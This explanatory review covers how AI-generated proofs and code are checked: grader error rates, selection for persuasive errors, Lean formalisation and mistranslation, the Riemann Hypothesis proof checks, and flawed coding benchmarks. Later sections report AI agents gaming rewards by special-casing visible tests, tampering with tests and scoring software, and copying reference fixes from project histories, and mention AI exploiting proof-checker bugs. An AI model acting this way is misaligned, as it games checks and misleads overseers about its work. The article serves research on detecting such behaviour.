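The referees reported that the systems often handled routine parts in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the most difficult step, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers for results that the papers did not contain. Several solutions to one problem copied phrases and notation from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. A grader who gave credit for detail or a scholarly appearance would have overrated many of the solutions.

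For the third batch, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A wrong proof could get a negative correctness score, while a blank submission or a result presented as partial got zero. This accounts for the time a reader loses on a wrong proof, and gives a system a reason to submit nothing rather than a doubtful proof.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil won the second batch by solving nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege declined to submit solutions to five problems, so three of its five submissions were correct. ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine is encouraging but doesn't measure its improvement, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

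### When graders disagree

Experts can agree on what a proof contains and still disagree on whether it passes. In the second batch, some referees had to ask the editors about the boundaries between the four categories. *RMA* (2026) describes another expert evaluation of solutions to First Proof problems, with at least three mathematicians assigned to each problem. For the first batch, it called a solution correct or incorrect only if all of them agreed, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

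*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes two grading standards that explain how such disagreements can arise. Suppose a proof states a difficult lemma but only outlines a plausible way to prove it. Under the olympiad standard, the missing argument is a substantial fault, but under the standard for research-level work it is minor unless the grader can show that the outlined approach fails. An automatic grader that follows one standard will look unreliable when researchers test it against the other.

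Two small datasets give some idea of how to compare automatic graders with experts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the referee reports from the second batch into a benchmark. It excluded one system whose proofs were full of errors, leaving only about 30 proofs.

*SnapJudge* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on proofs from papers withdrawn from a machine-learning conference. Reviewers had found a flaw in 17 of the proofs and described another 13 as correct. The model was instructed to assume that every proof has some problem, then judge how much repair the worst problem needs. Given one proof from each group, it rated the flawed one as worse 81% of the time, which is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The figure is rough because there were so few proofs, and reviewers may have missed flaws in the ones they described as correct.

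### What acceptance by a grader is worth

A grader can be right most of the time and still accept many wrong proofs if correct ones are rare. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, 100 of them correct, and a grader accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. The grader then accepts 90 correct proofs and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the proofs it accepts are wrong.

It accepts 90 of the 100 correct proofs and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so a third of the 135 proofs it accepts are wrong.

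With the same grader, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends heavily on how difficult the problems are. If half the proofs are correct, about 5% of the accepted ones are wrong. If 1% are correct, about 85% of the accepted ones are wrong. A grader's error rate on school problems is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust it on open research questions, even if its error rate is no higher there. At VeryTrace's error rates on ProcessBench, if 10% of solutions were correct, about half of the accepted ones would be wrong.

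Rejecting more of the wrong proofs helps more than accepting the last few correct ones. In the first example, the grader could accept only about one in every 1,000 wrong proofs if wrong proofs were to make up no more than 1% of those accepted. Requiring approval from two independent graders with the original error rates would cut the share of wrong proofs among those accepted from a third to just under 3%, but there would be no improvement if both graders made the same mistakes.

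### Why selection favours persuasive errors

The calculation above assumes that every wrong proof is equally likely to pass. But a system that writes many proofs and keeps the highest-scoring one also selects for proofs that the grader overrates.

Suppose 10% of a model's attempted proofs are correct, 89.9% contain an error that the grader detects, and 0.1% contain an error so persuasive that the grader scores them above correct proofs. The system submits the proof with the highest score.

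| Attempts | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the chosen proof is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 37% |

The first hundred attempts help a lot because they almost guarantee that at least one proof is correct. Further attempts mainly add chances for a persuasive error to appear. Real graders don't divide errors so neatly, but choosing the highest-scoring proof carries the same risk whenever some wrong proofs score higher than correct ones.

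The early experiments offer some evidence of this. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues found that their outcome-trained grader did slightly worse as the number of attempts grew, which they attributed to incorrect solutions that it rated highly. The process reward model still performed well on the same solutions. Wang and colleagues found that 7-billion-parameter graders chose less accurately as candidates were added, while a 70-billion-parameter grader kept improving. A small grader choosing among a large model's solutions did worse than a majority vote.

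Training a model against a grader can have a stronger effect, because errors that score well become more common in later attempts. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a process reward model's scores can exploit its flaws without reasoning any better. DeepSeek gave a similar reason for not using such graders to train R1.

A grader can be trained on the persuasive errors that fool it. Lightman and colleagues found such errors by sending labellers the wrong solutions that scored highest. This training has to continue as the generator changes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning improved a model so much that on MATH their original grader, used alone, chose among the model's answers less accurately than a majority vote did. Another option is to keep a separate grader or a human expert out of the search and training, and use them only for the final check.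 Translating the proof for a proof assistant means no grader has to judge the steps, but the translation then needs checking.

### Does step-level checking carry over to code?

Lightman and colleagues said they did not know how far their results would extend beyond mathematics. Part of the method is easy to apply to programming. If a model explains that a loop visits every item in a list once, or that a calculation never divides by zero, a grader can check the claim much as it would check a line of a proof. But a valid explanation may not match what the program does, so the grader also has to read the code.

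The code itself is harder to divide into steps that are right or wrong. In the program that splits a restaurant bill, the line that rounds each share down is a mistake only if no later line distributes the leftover pennies, so its correctness may depend on code that hasn't been written yet.

Coding agents, which open files, edit them and run commands, raise the same problem on a larger scale. Opening the wrong file first may do no harm, and an edit that breaks a test may be a sensible part of a larger change. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that, in agent tasks generally, a single action is not clearly right or wrong, and researchers have to estimate its correctness from eventual outcomes. For code, that could mean continuing from each action many times and counting how often the finished program passes its tests. The resulting labels would have the same faults as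 those in *Math-Shepherd*, and any gaps in the tests could introduce further errors.

Programs allow a kind of step check that ordinary prose does not. The same paper proposes checking each operation against a "contract" derived from the data types declared for its input and output. Software can do this without step labels or a trained grader. A contract for the bill-splitting program could require a list of whole numbers, one for each person. A program that returned text would fail this check, but three shares of 33 pence for a bill of 100 pence would pass unless the contract also required the shares to add up to the bill.

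## Translating proofs into a form a computer can check

A trained grader may overrate a confident argument, but a proof assistant checks every inference against fixed rules, so the proof's style makes no difference. Someone first has to translate the proof into a formal language, though, and the translation may not match the original. AI systems now do much of this work, which mathematicians call autoformalisation.

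### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, is also a programming language. Most programming languages give every expression a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and report an error if text appears where a number should be. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression, or term, of that type. Lean checks a proof by checking that the term has that type.

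Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The brackets introduce two statements, A and B, and a proof, h, that both are true. The statement to prove, "B and A", comes next, and its proof follows the `:=` sign. A proof of "B and A" consists of a proof of B followed by a proof of A. The pair h contains them in the other order, so `h.2` proves B and `h.1` proves A. Lean would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because it has a proof of A where the type requires a proof of B.

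Lean checks arithmetic in the same way. The proof `rfl` is valid when both sides of an equation compute to the same value, so Lean accepts it for `3 * 12 = 36` and rejects it for `3 * 12 = 38`.

People usually build long terms with short commands called tactics, such as `ring`, which proves algebraic identities. Lean's large elaborator expands these commands into a full term, and its much smaller kernel checks the term. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor who checks whether the accounts balance without needing to know the business. A faulty tactic may produce a bad term, but the kernel should then reject it, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

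Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reports that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code. He also explains why mathematicians trust the underlying logic. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found that careless talk of sets, such as the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, leads to contradictions. Lean uses type theory, in which such a set is a syntax error. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that standard set theory can be encoded in a type theory like Lean's, and that a version of that type theory can be encoded in set theory if some assumptions about very large infinite sets are added.

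### Gaps, axioms and bugs

In Lean, someone writing a proof can put `sorry` in place of a missing part. The file still compiles, with a warning, but any later theorem that uses the unfinished result also depends on the missing part. A built-in command lists every unproved assumption behind a theorem, including any use of `sorry`.

A finished proof normally relies on at most three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets the author form a new collection in which related objects count as equal, as 1 o'clock and 13 o'clock do on a clock face. The third, the axiom of choice, lets the author pick an element from any non-empty collection without giving a rule. Any other axiom needs an explanation, because an author could declare a famous conjecture as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

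Kernels can also have bugs, the worst of which are soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one such bug could be enough to prove any statement. A post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), cites a soundness bug that Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, described in August 2026. The post also mentions the worry that AI systems, which are prone to reward hacking, might exploit such bugs.

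The usual protection is to run the proof through several kernels. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This protection is weaker if the programmers all misunderstood the same rule.

Deliberate cheating is a separate problem. In a discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Violeta Hernández recalls that when someone proposed a blockchain of verified Lean proofs, other users immediately came up with many ways to cheat it. The same discussion mentions Comparator, a tool for checking that a submitted proof proves the intended theorem.

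### Lean's verdict as a training reward

Lean can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, giving 1 for each proof it accepts and 0 for each it rejects. Unlike a reward for the final answer, this works on proof problems, and it gives no credit when errors cancel out, because Lean rejects the whole proof if any line is wrong. But the reward depends only on the formal proof, so an English explanation beside it can be wrong without lowering the reward.

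Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, is the best-known early example. Another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and training reinforced the attempts that Lean accepted. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, taking up to three days on some of them. People translated the contest problems by hand. A mistranslation there would have meant solving a different problem, but mistranslations did less harm in training because proving or disproving the wrong statement is still practice.

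A model can also use Lean while it works, revising a proof until Lean accepts it. This approach has become very productive. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. It followed a 1995 exposition of the original argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Hales reports that the project generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which Hales proved, has about 500,000 lines and took about 20 person-years.

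### Two tasks with one name

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that both go by the name of autoformalisation:

- **Finding a formal proof.** The theorem already has a faithful formal statement, and the system also receives a proof in ordinary language. It succeeds if Lean accepts any proof of the statement, without `sorry` or extra axioms.
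- **Translating the text.** The system has to translate every definition, statement and proof in a paper or book without changing its meaning. Lean has to accept the result, but that isn't enough, because Lean would also accept a different statement with a valid proof.

Finding a formal proof shows that the theorem is true. It doesn't show that the original proof was valid.

They illustrate the difference with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this fact. The proof claimed that −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². It then claimed that both factors are nonnegative for x ≥ −1.

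Both claims are false. At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1, but the claimed factorisation gives −1. The factor x − 1 is negative whenever x < 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), a square multiplied by a factor that is nonnegative for x ≥ −1.

The researchers asked the chatbot to write their argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It worked out the correct multiplicities and returned a valid proof of the theorem. A proof of that kind might look like this:

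```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have key : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [key]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

A literal translation would not compile in Lean, because `ring` would fail on the wrong factorisation in the second line. The model therefore had to repair the argument or report the mistake. If it repaired the argument, someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original proof was right.

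A correct proof can also change in translation. The researchers supplied a proof that, for a symmetric matrix A, the diagonal entries of A² never have a negative sum. Their proof first rewrote the matrix in diagonal form. The chatbot's Lean version skipped that step and used the matrix's symmetry directly. Both arguments are valid, but Lean checked only the chatbot's.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

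The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of blow-up for a fluid subject to an outside force. It released a long paper and Lean code, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ in places.

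One difference is in the bound on solutions of the equation Nφ = F, where F is a known function that repeats in two directions and Nφ is the rate of change of φ along a fixed line. The paper bounds the size of φ and its first m derivatives using F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives of F.

The extra derivative comes from the method of proof. Both versions break F into waves, each with a frequency |k|. Solving the equation can magnify a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, while each additional derivative of F with a known bound shrinks the estimate by a similar factor. The terms are therefore at most proportional to (1 + |k|)⁻³ with four extra derivatives and (1 + |k|)⁻⁴ with five. Both series have finite sums in two dimensions, so the mismatch is no reason to think that the paper's estimate is false. But the Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes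 more about F, so it doesn't prove the paper's estimate.

The other, larger difference is in a later estimate about pressure, where the paper relies on a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof avoids that theorem with a different argument, which needs an extra derivative and leads to a different bound. The researchers found no way to recover the paper's bound from the one in Lean.

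They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If the proofs are distinct, the written one still needs a referee, because Lean has checked only the other. This matters more to mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's methods than to someone who only wants to know whether blow-up is possible.

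The comparison also shows that a model can help find mistranslations. GPT-6 Astra identified each of these mismatches in just over three minutes, although the researchers had told it which estimate to examine and that they suspected a problem. They describe the manual checking as "delicate and highly time consuming".

### What the undecidability result implies

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument starts with a textbook that defines a list of polynomials. For one of them, the textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which an equation has no solution in natural numbers, and sets r = 1/(n + 1). It then states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

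In the identity, r exists only if there is an n for which the equation has no solution. In one example, the equation is x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. This has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so r is undefined and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage.

Lean may accept a translation anyway. Its function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function silently sets n to 0 and r to 1, and the identity can then be proved.

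For a suitable list of polynomials, no program can always tell whether n exists, not even an imaginary one that can decide whether any given program will eventually stop (the halting problem). The proof builds on the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. A stronger version of the result puts the general translation problem above every level of a standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems.

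This rules out a translator that always gives a faithful translation when one exists and always refuses when none does. It doesn't make any particular paper hard to translate. The halting problem is also unsolvable, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. Authors usually prove that the objects they define exist, and a translator can include that proof. If the paper gives no proof, the translator can refuse, or add "if such an n exists" to the theorem and tell the reader. This translator would refuse some passages that have a faithful translation, but it would never invent a value for r.

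The theorem also doesn't predict how often real systems mistranslate. The researchers trace the failures they found in practice to a more ordinary cause. The systems keep revising the code until Lean accepts it, without checking whether the meaning has changed. The researchers say they are working on translators that produce only faithful translations, so they evidently don't think their theorem rules these out.

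### Does the formal statement mean the same thing?

Even someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true has to trust that its formal statement is right. The kernel can't check this, because it has no access to the original statement. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and compiles without errors. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3.

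In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Someone would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For instance, if a translator adds two contradictory assumptions, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them.

Default values can have a similar effect. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative. If the teacher in the pencil problem gave 3 pencils to each pupil, she would need 45 but have only 36. Lean would still accept a proof that she had `36 - 45 = 0` pencils left.

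A Lean expert can spot such errors in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of new definitions. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

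That is good evidence against some mistakes but not others. If a group were missing from the list, the theorem would be false and it should be impossible to prove. But if a faulty definition let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be true, though weaker than the original.

The measurements so far are limited. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena counts around 38 of those 290 (13%) in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard suspects that some formalisations were unfinished. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet done all the necessary checks. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers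 without Lean code because of a sign error.

In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated much of 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. As Bastounis and colleagues recount, Meta claimed in its paper to have succeeded on 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, could not find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Another member, Brian Nugent, looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had apparently proved only results already in Mathlib. Meta had tried to check whether the translations were faithful, but mainly by using other AI systems.

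These figures don't give a general error rate, because the 13% covers only missing main theorems and the 0% is one reader's verdict on one book. To estimate the rate properly, experts would need to compare a random sample of formal statements with the originals. This is becoming harder as projects grow. For example, UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* describes a translation of 7,654 pages of algebra and geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean.

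If a statement in Mathlib is mistranslated, people may misread what later theorems mean, especially if the mistake is in a definition. Bastounis and colleagues warn that one such mistake could invalidate everything built on the statement. This is too strong if the mistranslated statement has a proof, because anything deduced from it is still a valid theorem. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but think a careless effort would probably do lasting damage.

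The problem should be smaller for mathematicians who formalise their own work, because they already know what the theorem should state. Their main difficulty is reading the Lean version. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he uses AI to verify his papers and gives instructions for others who want to do the same.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. These zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge posted a four-page announcement but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). The proof existed only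 as about 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib.

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that develop Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof after applying four tests that Buzzard had published nine days earlier.

They began with the statement. Alpöge had used a version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, vetted by experts in Lean and number theory, rather than writing his own. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a classical result whose proof uses closely related functions. This is some evidence that the definitions are correct.

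The code also had to compile, which can be difficult for a library of that size. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported success and obtained the same raw proof file. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the log shows that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. A machine with no network connection also reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file exactly.

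Next, the checkers had to confirm that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not a lookalike, since an author could give a familiar name to a different definition somewhere in the 17 million lines. Members of the community wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and con-leche, showed that this statement matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.

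Finally, the checkers tested whether the proof was valid or exploited a flaw in Lean. Lean source files can run programs as they compile, so in principle they could interfere with the check. To prevent this, the checkers used an exported copy with the raw proof and no runnable code. Several kernels accepted it, including nanoda, which is written in Rust and took 28 minutes according to Xataka. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

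Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory is sound. These proofs address the possibility that every kernel follows the same faulty rule.

Some checks were still running after the announcement. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a news report from 22 November, states that, according to Sutherland's log, the official kernel had not finished checking the full export. ENTER.CO adds that this kernel had already accepted every module separately, so the delay gives little reason for doubt.

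Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if every checking program has an unnoticed bug. The checkers would also miss an error in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, because they all take the definitions as given. Such an error seems very unlikely, since so many people have looked at the statement, which is short and concerns a well-studied function. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", though he added that no human understands it yet.

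The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge's library also contains a proof of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. According to *Гипотеза Римана*, the comparison tools matched all five of the library's main theorems, including the generalised ones, to their intended statements.

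## Checking programs by running tests

When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem holds in every case it covers. Most software has no such proof, so programmers rely on tests. A program that passes its tests has given the expected results on the inputs the programmers chose, but it may still fail on others.

This short Python function is supposed to return the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(numbers):
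    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Suppose a program looks for the largest number in a list by starting with 0 and replacing it each time it reaches a larger number. The program correctly returns 8 for [3, 8, 5] and 7 for [7]. For [−4, −2, −9] it returns 0, which isn't in the list, because no negative number is greater than 0. Tests that use only lists of positive numbers will never reveal the mistake.

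Random inputs may not help much either. If each number in a list of ten is equally likely to be positive or negative, only 1 list in 1,024 is entirely negative, so 100 such tests would miss the mistake about 91% of the time. A programmer who thought to try negative numbers would find it with one test. Programmers also measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, but the list [3, 8, 5] alone runs every line of this function without revealing the mistake.

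Starting from the first number in the list instead of 0 fixes the mistake, but the new function crashes on an empty list, where the old one returned 0. The task doesn't say what should happen with an empty list, so a test that expects 0 would reject a reasonable solution. Tests can therefore accept wrong programs and reject correct ones.

### Wrong programs that pass

HumanEval, an early benchmark from OpenAI, has 164 short programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which creates extra test inputs with a language model and by altering existing inputs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. The larger test set exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests.

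Later benchmarks use real software. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses reported problems, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. A coding agent is given the issue and the code, but not the tests, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The tests come from the project's own fix, called the reference fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened in 2024.

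In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the reference fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from it. A difference isn't always a mistake, so they inspected 77 of the patches that differed by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

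One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy raised an error when creating an ordinary point because it wrongly detected imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error, but SymPy then also accepted points that really had imaginary coordinates.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) retested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents. They first added tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. Then they had a model write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to catch those. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the agents' patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

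Running more lines helped only a little, as the `largest` example suggests. Newly written tests caught at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Aiming for better coverage raised this to 198, and adding the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

Some of these rejections depend on what a program should handle. In one task, 25 patches passed on a database password without converting it to text. They worked for text passwords, the only kind the original test covered, but failed when the password was a number. These patches are wrong only if the program has to accept such passwords. The researchers also found that their own tests were too strict on 53 tasks, and corrected them by hand before calculating the results.

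A similar problem affects training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a large set of training tasks built in the same way as SWE-bench. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models classified it as incorrect and a script showed that it had broken something that worked before. By this rule, 26.1% of the 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong. That percentage may be somewhat too high, because two of the researchers checked 15 of these verdicts, and one agreed with only 10 and the other with 12. It could also be too low, because the rule misses patches that break nothing but don't finish the task.

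The estimates of 11%, 20% and 26% come from different agents, tasks and definitions, so they don't show that the problem is getting worse.

### Correct programs that fail

SWE-bench's tests came from changes that developers had already made, and they often check details specific to those changes. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), engineers who screened a sample of the original tasks flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude such tasks.

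OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many flawed problems had passed the benchmark's screening. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention.

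For example, one issue was a request to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a program expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the description. A working solution that gives its function a different name fails before the tests start.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because its o3 model often failed them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 if all the others are sound.

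OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks out of 731 (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). Both counts include tasks with misleading descriptions or tests that let incomplete fixes pass, as well as tasks with tests that are too strict.

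A model can still pass a broken task. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so even by the lower count, at least 7.7% of the benchmark's tasks were broken ones that it passed. It could have passed them by submitting an incomplete fix, guessing an unstated requirement correctly, or recalling the original code.

Others have reached roughly similar conclusions. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that an audit of the whole set found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve sampled 30 tasks and estimated that the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve used a language model as the judge and has a competing benchmark, so its figures need independent confirmation.

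METR found much less of a problem when it had maintainers, the people who run open-source projects, review some patches that had failed on SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only 1 of 27 issues. The sample is small, and the review measured something slightly different, because a task can have an unfair test even if every patch that failed it was also wrong for some other reason.

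Unfair tests also seem to be more common among the tasks that models fail, so a model's repeated failure on a task may be due to the test. Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks they judged. In a sample of the original tasks, the share was 74% among those that their model never solved in eight attempts and 20% among those it sometimes solved. For one task, adding one sentence to the description raised the model's successes from none to seven out of eight.

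### When passing the tests earns the reward

Developers who train coding agents usually give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent can see that the tests for `largest` use only [3, 8, 5] and [7]. It could write a program that returns 8 for the first list, 7 for the second and 0 for everything else. This is called special-casing, and it earns the same reward as a correct function.

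On a hard problem, special-casing may be the only approach that earns any reward. If one of eight attempts passes by special-casing and the other seven are honest attempts that fail, GRPO makes special-casing more likely and the honest approaches less likely.

Hiding the tests makes special-casing difficult, but an agent can still cheat in other ways. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) mentions changing or deleting tests, and making a program exit early with a success signal. An agent may also find the original fix, because people who build these tasks usually copy a project's whole history before resetting its files to an earlier date. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after it found models copying solutions from these histories.

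In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) measured how often its agents did things during training that might count as cheating. An automated reviewer checked the commands and edits in each attempt. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it.

| Behaviour | Share of all attempts | Pass rate when it occurred |
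|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the scoring software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Retrieving material from the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The overall pass rate was 60.0%. Attempts that retrieved part of the solution passed more often, and attempts that involved tampering passed less often, perhaps because agents tampered when they were stuck. Some of these actions can be innocent, since human programmers also search a project's history.

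The team then filtered out tasks with unclear descriptions or mismatched tests, and monitored what the agents did as well as the final code. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share passed honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If the two shares add up to the total, the pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the model would have seemed worse to anyone who looked only at test results.

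When a task had an unfair test, Zhang and colleagues either added the missing requirement to the description or removed the task. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than the same model trained on the original tasks. The effect of wrong patches on training is less clear. Adding tests that caught a quarter of them made no detectable difference, but most wrong patches still earned a reward, so the experiment doesn't show that rewarding them is harmless.

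### Tasks that only cheating can pass

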